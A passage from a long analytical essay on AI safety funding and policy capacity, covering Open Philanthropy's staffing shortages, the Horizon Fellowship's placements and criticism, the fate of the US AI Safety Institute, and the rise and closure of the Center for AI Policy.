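Running such a fund also takes a lot of staff time. Habryka later estimated that the round took his staff around eight months of work, in addition to $20,000 for each of the five evaluators. He thought another round would be unsustainable without roughly $500,000 a year, and one of the main obstacles was that he could not find anyone to pay for it. He recalled that Open Philanthropy was among the funders that declined.

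### Too few people to judge grants

Open Philanthropy had much more money than Lightspeed but was very short of people to give it away. Berger wrote that its grants to reduce catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff running those programmes had only doubled, so each employee was responsible for about three and a half times as much money as before. He admitted that when politicians and the public suddenly took an interest in AI, Open Philanthropy did not have the staff to take all the opportunities that followed.

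In autumn 2023 Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 posts across its catastrophic risk teams, including one for making grants for US AI policy advocacy. In *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session about the posts, a reader asked why it had not hired sooner. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led its grantmaking on AI governance since about 2019, answered that his strategy had kept changing for several years, and he had felt it was risky to hire people for jobs that might disappear through no fault of their own. He wrote that "in retrospect, this was a mistake" and that he wished he had begun to expand the team by 2021 at the latest.

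By 2022 Muehlhauser had so much to do that he felt forced to hire anyway, and he recruited three people without advertising publicly. All of them were still overbooked and "turning down opportunities for lack of bandwidth constantly". The technical side was also short-staffed. Its first grantmakers had left to do research themselves, and Ajeya Cotra, who took over in late 2022, had only just gained one colleague. Open Philanthropy thought it was probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars that it could have spent better with more hours of scrutiny.

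Advertising did not solve the problem quickly. Hiring often took two to three months from application. About three weeks before the deadline, only 53 people had applied for the technical safety posts and roughly twice as many for governance. Two staff members said that without the top few candidates in earlier rounds, they would probably have made far fewer hires, or none. One suspected the bar had been a little too high. Open Philanthropy also paid less than the AI companies, which were competing for the same technical people.

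In March 2024 the hiring round was nearly over, and Berger expected it to produce between 10 and 15 hires. The Senate forums, the executive order and the Bletchley Park summit had already happened. The new staff could help with later work, but they arrived too late for the opportunity that had made hiring them seem so necessary.

This is strong evidence against premise 4, at least for Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser's regret was about 2021, when hardly anyone in Congress was asking about AI catastrophe. A funder that noticed the opportunity in spring 2023 and began hiring the same day would have struggled to have new grantmakers at work before the autumn. It could have acted much faster if it had hired them two years earlier, when nobody could be sure the opportunity would come.

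One way Open Philanthropy could spend more without more staff was to make large grants to established institutions. Its two grants to RAND in spring 2023 left the details to RAND's chief executive, so they probably took far less staff time than dozens of small grants would have. RAND already had experts and government contacts, and according to Politico, it had helped draft Biden's order by October. Nobody has shown that the new money paid for that work, but a large think tank is clearly better placed than a new group to use a sudden gift within six months. However, few such institutions were interested in AI catastrophe, and a research organisation is a poor substitute for campaigners if a funder wants Congress to pass a bill.

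Another option was to let other people choose the grants. Open Philanthropy had experience with this, having just completed a $150 million challenge that funded other grantmakers to work on problems such as malnutrition and tuberculosis. In AI, it had too few people to distribute its money, but the Long-Term Future Fund had people who could judge small grants and needed more money to make them. Lawrence Chan, who was helping the fund evaluate AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of those he saw, far more than it could afford. A few million dollars more would probably have eased both shortages within weeks. But the projects would mostly have been small and technical again, so they would have had little effect on Congress.

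### The fear of waste and the fear of delay

Berger described Open Philanthropy's expansion in 2023 as "more about staffing than funding", since grants for catastrophic risks had not yet risen much. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI risk work, therefore did not front-load its grants in the year when others were urging the field to hurry. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a rush of money distorted AI policy in 2023, although smaller funders and individual organisations may still have moved too fast.

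Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" that Berger saw in some spending on catastrophic risks before FTX collapsed. So it kept its higher bar even after deciding, during 2023, to try to double its spending on these risks over the next few years. It would increase the budget only if it found enough good projects. Berger estimated that the supply of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At 50% a year, the supply would double in less than two years, so the plan was hardly reckless, but it was not designed for an opportunity that might end within months.

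The other fear was that moving slowly would mean missing opportunities. Berger had already concluded from the long delay over lead poisoning that his organisation was too willing to wait for more information. He thought it had made a similar mistake by hiring too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks.

These two lessons conflict less than they seem to. Rashness had been a problem of judgement, and the best protection against it is enough capable people to read applications. A shortage of such people also made Open Philanthropy slow. Hiring earlier would have reduced both risks, whereas lowering the bar in 2023 would have reduced the risk of slowness but increased the risk of rashness. The main drawback of hiring early is that some staff might have too little to do, but so large a funder could easily have afforded a few unneeded salaries.

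### Spending since 2024

Open Philanthropy did speed up, first in technical research. It committed about $50 million to technical AI safety in 2024, more than its database shows for all AI safety work in 2023. Berger still judged this "too slow" and wrote in March 2025 that his staff were "playing catchup". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people, including a failed search for someone to lead the technical programme. He also said that disappointment with earlier grants had made his colleagues slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals for at least another $40 million of technical work.

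Open Philanthropy issued its first public request for proposals in AI governance in 2024, covering six subjects. That was a year after the forums, and Berger thought politicians' interest in AI safety had fallen that year. If he was right, some of the grants that hiring made possible reached policy work when money was harder to use there. Those grants would still be worthwhile if the recipients were preparing for the next chance to influence policy.

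Berger also called it a "central (and open) question" whether Open Philanthropy should advise Moskovitz and Tuna to spend significantly faster because AI was advancing so quickly. He wrote that the answer depended partly on whether it could find projects able to absorb the money quickly and still do enough good per dollar. Premise 4 concerned the same issue two years earlier, when the staff was smaller.

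The total has grown. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that the organisation, by then called Coefficient Giving, had directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. That figure covers every cause, so it does not show how much AI policy gained. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. That one grant, which may cover several years, is more than three-quarters of what the database shows for all of AI safety in 2023. Redwood had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack that summer at OpenAI's request, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

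Coefficient has most clearly front-loaded its spending in global health. In December 2025 it promised $175 million for 2026 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help poor people, and the following July it raised this to $1 billion. In November 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) announced a further $3.5 billion. Reid explained that Coefficient expected much more philanthropic money in the coming years, so it made sense to fund good projects now and help organisations grow until they could use the later money. The same reasoning would apply to AI policy, where new donors are also likely. But while GiveWell's charities can use more money to hand out more malaria nets, it is much harder to see what an AI policy organisation would do with ten times its budget next year.

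Coefficient Giving has been trying to make AI work easier to fund on a large scale. In 2026 it appointed its first managing director of public policy, Caleb Watney, who oversees its work on US AI policy and had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In September, through its *Project Tailwind*, it appealed for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives and take on problems "that no one owns". It was advertising for grantmakers in 2023, but its appeal for founders suggests that it now has more money than people to give it to.

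The Long-Term Future Fund also went from lacking money to lacking people willing to run it. In 2023 it begged for donations, and it was able to fill a gap of several million dollars in a few months. It has now closed because its managers decided to step back, and they had to discuss what to do with the leftover money (*Closing the LTFF*). EA Funds has started a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, under a new leader.

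Money for elections has grown fastest, from almost nothing in 2023. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported three weeks before the November midterms that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Campaigns can spend money quickly because a committee can buy advertising within days and needs few experts to do it. Donors who want to influence AI policy quickly therefore have an option that hardly existed in 2023, although most charitable money still cannot be spent this way.

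The supply of cash could fail again. In November 2026, Chen asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter had got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of their wealth tied up in AI, and the employees of AI companies who may become the next large donors obviously do. The squeeze of 2022 began with one cryptocurrency exchange and one company's shares, but a crash in AI would hit nearly all of these donors together. Another comment was that money might matter much less after such a crash, presumably because dangerous AI would be further away. Even so, a funder saving for the next political opening has good reason to keep some of its savings outside AI shares.

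## Capacity that outlasts attention

A funder can hold shares between one political opening and the next, but in 2023 it could also have bought durable capacity. The value of that capacity would depend on how much of it survived. Some of the capacity that funders and governments built between 2022 and 2024 is now old enough to check how much has survived.

### Officials, contacts and bills

Nobody has measured these things well, but rough estimates for four examples are:

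| Example | Time to build | How long it lasts | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained official | About a year to place, longer to become senior | Years in policy work, perhaps months in one post | Resignation or a new administration |
| A relationship with a staffer | A meeting or two | About two years | Staff turnover, new duties, lost elections |
| A drafted bill | A few months | A year or two without revision | New technology or a rival bill |
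| A government institute | About a year | Many years, though its mission may change | A hostile president, or a Congress that withholds money |

Lisa Einstein's career shows that an official can rise quickly and leave soon after. She was among the first 15 fellows on the programme that became the Horizon Fellowship, and in 2022 she joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend government networks and essential services. CISA made her its senior adviser on AI in 2023 and its first chief AI officer in August 2024. She resigned in February 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025), after about six months in the post and a few weeks after President Trump took office. A company or think tank could still use her knowledge, but CISA had to manage without it.

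A relationship with a staffer is far cheaper. Akash Wasil found about four useful allies in two months. Most of the staffers he met were fairly junior, and junior staffers often leave a post within about two years. If half leave every two years, roughly 35% remain after three, so one or two of his four would still have been in their posts in summer 2026. Cook and Corlouer's guess about how fast influence decays gives nearly the same answer. Some who leave will move to a committee or an agency, where they may be more useful.

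A staffer who stays may still stop working on AI. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* that as late as October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI, though Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first. Elections also change how useful a contact is, because the majority party chairs the committees and hires most of their staff. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will take over the majority in January 2027. Advocates who spent the past two years getting to know only the party in charge will need to build new relationships.

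A small team could write a bill in a few months, but the bill expires if Congress has not passed it by the end of the two-year congressional term, and a sponsor then has to introduce it again. More than 150 AI bills expired this way in January 2025. The frontier AI bills now before Congress will expire in the first days of January 2027 unless Congress passes them within weeks.

A bill is easy to reintroduce but harder to keep up to date with the technology. Biden's executive order identified the most advanced models mainly by how much computing power was used to train them. Since 2024, companies have made much of their progress by having models compute for longer when answering, so a bill copied from the order would now need rewriting. Keeping a bill ready therefore means paying somebody to revise it, possibly for years.

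A spare draft bill is also worth less when other people have drafted their own. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Few people could have offered a senator a finished bill in 2023, but three years later, offices probably had more need of someone who could tell them which existing bills would work.

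### How Horizon puts people into government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is the field's best-documented attempt to supply such people. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, helped launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. While recruiting there, he met many people who understood AI but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he had wanted to send the technical people somewhere for training, but few suitable programmes existed.

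Open Philanthropy agreed to try the idea. Its grants page lists $2,869,940 in January 2022 for the first class of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including the cost of running the programme. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Zwetsloot set up Horizon as a separate organisation that year, and it took over the fellowship.

Horizon selects, trains and pays fellows and helps them find a host, which directs their work. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applications for the next class closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March 2027, look for a host in April and May, and typically start work in the summer. Nearly all find a place. Junior fellows stay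 for six months and others for a year, with the possibility of a second term.

The base salary for most fellows was $105,000 in 2023 and is now $130,000. Zwetsloot wanted the pay to be high enough not to put people off, but low enough not to attract anyone who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

This timetable makes the main fellowship too slow for a sudden opening. Someone who applies at the deadline starts work nine months to a year later, whereas the Senate forums of 2023 began and ended within three months. Horizon now also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people in the executive branch as soon as possible. It can do this quickly because its fellows already have government or policy experience.

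Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. The largest grant, $11.8 million in 2023, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and made up about 39% of the total. The next two grantmakers gave about $14 million combined. Both manage accounts for individual donors whose names need not become public, so outsiders cannot tell how many independent donors Horizon has. Zwetsloot says Horizon refuses money from anyone who seems to want particular policy outcomes.

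### What the retention figures can show

Horizon's reported results are very good. Founders Pledge, evaluating Horizon for donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reported that it had placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who had completed the fellowship was still working in policy or public service. The previous year's call for applicants, copied in Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, reported more than 85 fellows and alumni. The latest call reports more than 100, and says over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs.

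These figures don't account for what the fellows would have done otherwise. Horizon chooses people who want public-service careers, so many would probably have found such a job without it. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge Horizon's effect on careers with confidence, although the fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service.

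*How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, from Harvard's People Lab, makes the missing comparison for other programmes. It uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American fellowships to compare fellows with similarly motivated finalists. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship, and were still significantly more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting.

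If Horizon's effect is similar, about 30 of every 100 alumni work in government because of the fellowship, and most of the others who stayed would have got in without it. The comparison is rough because Horizon also counts policy jobs outside government. But the eight-year result is better evidence that this kind of capacity lasts than anything Horizon has published about itself.

A fellow can also stay in government for years without affecting AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked for signs of influence and found mostly coincidences. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican whose office had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had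 helped shape the bill. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence act, but the final law left it out.

Another fellow studied AI export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers them, and received an offer to continue working in government. There is no public evidence that a former fellow was involved in the department's action against Anthropic in June 2026.

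Horizon does not tell fellows what to work on, so a funder cannot count on them to pursue its goals. One of the first fellows helped run a federal programme that distributed free COVID tests and masks. Others have published essays criticising the apocalyptic arguments about AI that motivated Horizon's first funder. Anyone who supports Horizon to reduce catastrophic risk is betting that better-informed officials will take the danger seriously, but some of them may conclude that it is exaggerated.

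The same independence probably helps the network last. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A programme that placed people with only one party would have lost much of its value after one election.

### Politico's investigation of the fellows

The first fellows had been in Washington for more than a year before the national press took much notice. In October 2023, a month after the first Senate forum, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It described the fellows as part of a sprawling network that was pushing policymakers to focus on remote dangers instead of harms that AI was already causing. Photographs from inside the forum, which was closed to the public, showed at least two of the fellows.

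Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not draft legislation or advise lawmakers on subjects where their backers stood to gain. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expected a licensing system to entrench the few companies that could afford to comply.

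David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more worried about concealment. He compared Horizon to a supposedly independent foundation that supplied Congress with foreign policy experts on behalf of the pro-Israel lobby. He wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and that its fellows disagreed about them. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it paid for the programme directly. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to older programmes,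 such as TechCongress, that pay for fellows in Congress.

The accusation about money looks weak, because Moskovitz had promised to give the profits away and one of Anthropic's founders had publicly opposed licensing that June. The accusation of concealment is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy's website names the first 15 fellows and their hosts, and Politico took much of its information from Horizon's own site. But according to an August 2022 document that Politico found, the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, though candidates did not need any particular worldview. The document still fits awkwardly with the claim that nobody screened for beliefs. Zwetsloot also did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

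Even if nobody was seeking a profit, there was a problem because a donor with strong views about AI policy was paying people who might help write it. Letting Horizon choose the fellows reduced that problem, but the donor still helped decide that Congress should have free experts on AI and biosecurity rather than on, say, housing.

Funding capacity would not have kept a funder from making enemies. The fellowship took no positions and asked Congress for nothing, which put it about as far from a rushed campaign as AI policy work could be. It still attracted hostile coverage, just as its placements became valuable. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". About two years later, the Washington Examiner was still quoting Stretton's objection.

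The damage to Horizon seems to have been modest, since it kept growing and offices in both parties took its fellows. Berger wrote the following spring that it was good for people to ask hard questions about his organisation's incentives, and that its grantees disagreed profoundly about the risks. Horizon could easily have weakened the story somewhat by publishing its donors and the size of their gifts before a reporter asked.

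### How early work helped in 2023

Berger also argued that patient investment made a fast response possible. In his view, many of the people Open Philanthropy had supported since 2015 were "well-prepared" when politicians became interested. On this account, building capacity and moving quickly are more like two stages of the same work than competing approaches.

Horizon's history supports him. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Georgetown centre helped create the job in which Zwetsloot noticed the shortage of technical people. The fellowship followed, and in the summer of 2022 one of the first fellows joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. About a year later Heinrich became a co-host of the Senate's AI forums. No one could have planned that in January 2022, but a funder who puts enough capable people in enough offices can expect some of them to be in the right place. In a quicker example,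 the Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and organised the statement on extinction a few months later.

If capacity makes campaigning more effective, a funder's best choice depends on how much capacity already exists. Suppose the good done during an opening, measured in points, equals the field's units of capacity multiplied by the millions of dollars it spends on campaigning. If earlier grants have left 4 units, another $1 million of campaigning adds 4 points. The funder could instead use the $1 million to buy one unit of capacity for the next opening, when it expects the field to spend $5 million on campaigning. If 70% of that unit survives and there is a 63% chance that the opening comes in time, the purchase adds about 2.2 points in expectation. Campaigning is therefore the better choice, but if earlier grants had left only 1 unit, it would add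 just 1 point and the funder should build capacity instead.

So Berger's argument is mainly a reason to have built capacity before 2023. A funder who had done so had a stronger case for spending on advocacy that year than one starting from nothing. The simple comparison between a campaign and capacity leaves this out, because it is based on the assumption that the value of each is independent of the other.

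Preparation also helps mainly with the kind of opening a funder has prepared for. The field had plenty of researchers but few lobbyists and no finished bill, so in 2023 it was readier to help the White House than Congress.

Berger was assessing his own organisation's grants, so his judgement should carry somewhat less weight. But Politico found that supporters and critics of the network agreed that one reason for its growth was that Washington had very few staff who understood the technology. That scarcity would have made almost any expert already in place more valuable. The House still had hardly any dedicated AI staff in October 2026, which suggests that the opportunity lasted longer than the political mood. Zwetsloot himself has said that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution and that government needs permanent experts of its own.

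### Public institutions first

Anton Leicht thought early attempts at AI regulation had mostly made enemies. He argued that the first opening for policy might have been better used to put permanent experts in place, by building, funding and safeguarding public institutions and writing them into law. He meant above all the AI safety institutes that several governments had set up since 2023.

Leicht reasoned that companies organise against rules that cost them money but seldom against a new office. When they do complain, they usually object to a particular duty of the office. Meanwhile the office can hire experts and earn a reputation, so at the next chance to make policy, lawmakers will hear recommendations from an established government body. Leicht made an important exception for institutes that have to enforce a disputed law or begin as part of a disputed policy, because they inherit the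 dispute. He thought the American institute was at risk of this because it was tied to Biden's executive order.

The US AI Safety Institute took about a year to become a working institution. The Biden administration announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, and placed it in the Commerce Department's standards agency. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024. In August the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models for testing, and in November it hosted its foreign counterparts in San Francisco.

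Two months later Trump revoked the order, and Kelly left in February 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said it wanted the center to concentrate on national security, American competitiveness and voluntary standards. The following month the administration's AI plan assigned it to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, which was close to its earlier work.

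Leicht was therefore right that an institute would be more durable than an executive order. He was also right to worry about its origins, since the institute lost its director, its name and part of its purpose. Britain's institute fared better. A Conservative government created it, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election, though the institute also later replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

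It is less clear that advocates could have done much more to protect the American institute. A bipartisan bill to write it into law passed the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. The institute entered 2025 without that protection and survived because the new administration found a use for it.

Putting institutions first would have needed approval from the same Congress that declined to pass a licensing bill. This would have been an easier request than licensing, and a field that asked for nothing else could perhaps have got it into a defence act or a budget. But charitable money was badly suited to lobbying for it, and donors cannot simply pay for a federal agency, though they can pay for fellows to work in one.

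Leicht's larger claim was that a credible institution would prove its worth at the next opening for AI policy, which came in 2026. When the government made Anthropic withdraw its models that June, it relied on export controls, a power the institute does not have. The institute's staff may have supplied the technical judgement behind the decision, but outsiders can't tell because the administration has refused to release information about its testing framework. The three main proposals in Congress would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which has been testing advanced models since 2024 and so would not have to learn how from scratch.

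## The Center for AI Policy and the cost of hiring quickly

The Center for AI Policy set out to get a licensing law through Congress while politicians were interested, and it is the best-documented organisation built on the closing-window argument. It began work in June 2023 and ran out of money two years later. Its last director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations in May 2025 in the first of seven posts, collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance*. Tristan Williams, a former research fellow, wrote a separate account after the center closed. Both were trying to persuade people to fund advocacy, which makes their claims about its achievements somewhat less reliable and their admissions of what went wrong more credible.

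### A "stop button" for AI

In its 2023 launch statement, the Center for AI Policy promised to use "this policy window" while others gathered influence for later, but it also hoped to build a coalition for the future. It said it would draft legislation itself and tell policymakers openly that it worried about human extinction.

The proposed law would give the federal government what the center called a "stop button". A new authority would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems, and keep Congress and the White House informed about catastrophic risks. In a clear emergency, it could shut down work on the most capable models. Developers would be strictly liable for extreme harms, so victims would not have to prove that a company had been careless. The center thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years to avoid a catastrophe, and it intended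 the law to make that possible.

Thomas Larsen was chief executive, Green-Lowe was legislative director, and Jakub Kraus ran operations. The center's first funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and money was already short. In its statement, the center advertised for a policy analyst and a communications director but warned that it did not know how many people it could afford. According to Green-Lowe, the center launched with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience.

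The center published the first full edition of its model bill in April 2024, ten months after it launched and four months after the last Senate forum. The bill was much more detailed than the one-page framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. But Akash Wasil had needed such a bill in spring 2023, and by April 2024 the opportunity the center was founded to use had largely passed. Green-Lowe later wrote that the opportunity of spring 2023 was arguably "wasted" because people worried about AI lacked both a concrete policy to offer and a political network to support one.

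By 2025 he had given up expecting Congress to act in any particular year. He wanted staffers to become comfortable with the center's proposals, so that they would turn to those proposals after a disaster or under pressure from a mass movement. This was close to what the launch statement had said other organisations were doing. The bill had also changed by then, and an April 2025 edition, written to appeal more to Republicans, relied mainly on compulsory private audits, with a small government office that could block a model if the audit was inadequate.

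### Meetings and influence

In two years the center held 406 meetings with congressional staffers. It also ran eight briefings on subjects such as AI in education and cybersecurity, which reached more than 150 staffers. This output is evidence that a small team worked hard, but it doesn't show that anyone in Congress did anything differently.

The number of meetings is also hard to interpret. Green-Lowe wrote that the center met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. The center's 406 meetings average about 50 a quarter over its life, so either there were few such people or the regular meetings began late. Wasil alone had at least that many meetings in two months, but mostly with junior staff. The center often held repeat meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, who have far more say over bills. Some of these senior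 staff contacted the center for advice, which is better evidence of influence than the total number of meetings.

The strongest evidence of the center's influence is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The edits included giving a safety office more powers and protecting safety officials' financial independence. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, so the edits never took effect. Green-Lowe reasonably blamed an unusually unproductive Congress.

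The center also endorsed about a dozen bills. Endorsements are another output, since any organisation can issue one, but three sponsors quoted the center in their press releases, so they evidently valued its support. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million helping sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers, which mainly shows how few groups were doing this work. In 2025 several offices invited the center to suggest additions to the annual defence and spending bills. It sent fifteen proposals, but closed before Congress had finished with either bill.

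Williams said that nobody really knows whether the center had an impact. He thought its main value was in relationships that would have become useful at a critical moment.

### Easy money and hard recruitment

The center made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the original volunteer team left soon after. Green-Lowe had been hired to work on legislation, but now also had to manage the staff, recruit and write every funding application. The center did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025. On average it had about six full-time employees.

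Money was easy to raise in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to find and recruit each new employee, and about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. He hired as quickly as he could find people who seemed to fit.

Several people told Williams that hiring too quickly was probably the center's most significant mistake. Some employees were badly matched to their jobs, and the team lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A restructuring helped somewhat but left some people in roles that did not suit their backgrounds. The center also lacked a clear direction, so its staff came to disagree about how to pursue its mission. Williams thought this disagreement made the center's advocacy less effective and contributed to the early departure of two founding members. He would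 not blame a funder for counting that against the center.

The shortage of technical expertise probably mattered because the bill depended on technical definitions. It identified dangerous models partly by how much computing power went into training them. Critics objected that such thresholds would soon be out of date, and Green-Lowe replied that the bill would create an office to keep them current. Some readers of the launch statement also thought the center had understated how many companies its rules would affect.

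He himself attributes the staffing problems more to the labour market. People who understood AI risk rarely knew how Congress worked, and people who knew Congress rarely understood AI risk, so the center had to teach each group the other's subject. When it tried offering lower salaries in 2024, the applicants had "serious and obvious problems". Experienced lobbyists with families and mortgages also tend to want a longer commitment than a one-year grant can support. By 2025 the center had three government relations specialists with at least ten years' experience each, so its team was much stronger when it closed than when it launched.

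The two accounts are compatible, but neither fits the simple explanation that fear of missing the window caused the hiring mistakes. Most of the hiring took place in 2024, after the Senate forums had ended, and plentiful money better explains its speed. The donors were also hurrying, and a half-hour call leaves little time to ask who will do the technical work or why the founders are leaving.

The center's income fell by more than half in 2025, while it was spending about $133,000 a month, or $1.6 million a year. At the beginning of May it had about $150,000, enough for little more than a month. Green-Lowe denied that this was a planning failure, because he had chosen a team that looked modest for the funding available in 2024. But nobody had guaranteed that funding, and the center had agreed to pay ten salaries without a reserve. If its 2024 income had roughly matched its budget, half that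 income would have paid for about five people. Hiring more slowly might therefore not have saved the center by itself, though a smaller payroll in 2024 would have left some savings for 2025.

The center's status as a 501(c)(4) made the shortage worse, because much of the field's money was charitable. Green-Lowe thought that about 40% of the center's work could have qualified for charitable money. He was setting up a companion charity to take over that work, but the tax authorities had not approved the application when the center ran out of money. An organisation that expected to last would have had good reason to apply in 2023.

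### What the funders said

In 2025 the center asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and at least five other funders for money, and all of them declined. Green-Lowe wrote in May that none had offered specific criticism. But in its rejection, which he published in full a few weeks later, Open Philanthropy praised the center's policy ideas, expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes", and described its lobbying record as better than expected but still not strong enough.

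The same letter confirmed that Open Philanthropy had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy organisations, because political sensitivities and less favourable tax treatment made money for them scarce. The letter also said that several other advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were not enough donors for all of them. It therefore supports both explanations for the center's closure: the center looked weaker at lobbying than its competitors, and it was competing for an unusually small amount of money.

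Other funders said less. Longview told the center that its donors could not fund all the promising opportunities it had found in AI policy. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the center earlier, gave much the same reason. One evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund, who had worked at the center until February 2024, told Green-Lowe that political advocacy seemed unpromising in general and that the center was not getting the results he wanted. He offered several times to write out his objections but never did.

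Readers of the appeal interpreted this silence differently. One commenter warned of adverse selection, arguing that when every major funder has passed on an organisation, there is usually a reason, and that funders have little to gain by publishing it. Another suspected that funders with financial or personal ties to AI companies avoided anything that might slow those companies down, but acknowledged that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the center. A third, who worked in government relations, thought that press coverage like Politico's had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors.

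*Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) favours advocacy for regulation over technical research. The donor slept on the decision and gave $10,000, guessing that the larger funders were too timid but accepting that the center might be ineffective for some reason outsiders could not see. It is hard to make a better judgment without the funders' private information.

Williams first assumed that funders were against advocacy. He changed his mind after talking to people who knew the funders, and several of these people blamed problems specific to the center. He came to think that most funders would pay for advocacy but expected too much of it. One reason he considered for their caution was that a weak group might use up the limited time staffers have for the subject. He doubted this, because a good meeting can make a staffer more willing to take the next one. Representative Bill Foster, for example,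 came to a center event where students demonstrated dangerous uses of AI, and later attended other events on AI safety.

The other reason was that advocacy can do harm, for instance by making AI a partisan issue, whereas failed research usually just wastes money. Williams agreed that this justified a higher bar but thought funders had set it too high. Nobody has published a figure for where the bar was or should have been, so outsiders can't settle this part of the dispute.

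### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe's broader complaint was that the field paid for far too much research. *An Activist View of AI Governance* puts the ratio in US AI governance at about three researchers for every advocate. To estimate this, he went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of every relevant organisation he knew of and sorted staff by job title. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one.

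The count is rough, and he has shown the underlying list only to people he trusts. He left out the center's own ten staff because they were about to lose their jobs. Counting all of them as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out three British research groups with a total of 64 researchers. Including those groups would raise the ratio to 4.8. Some researchers brief policymakers too. He calculated that if each spends a tenth of the week doing so, half as effectively as a professional, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

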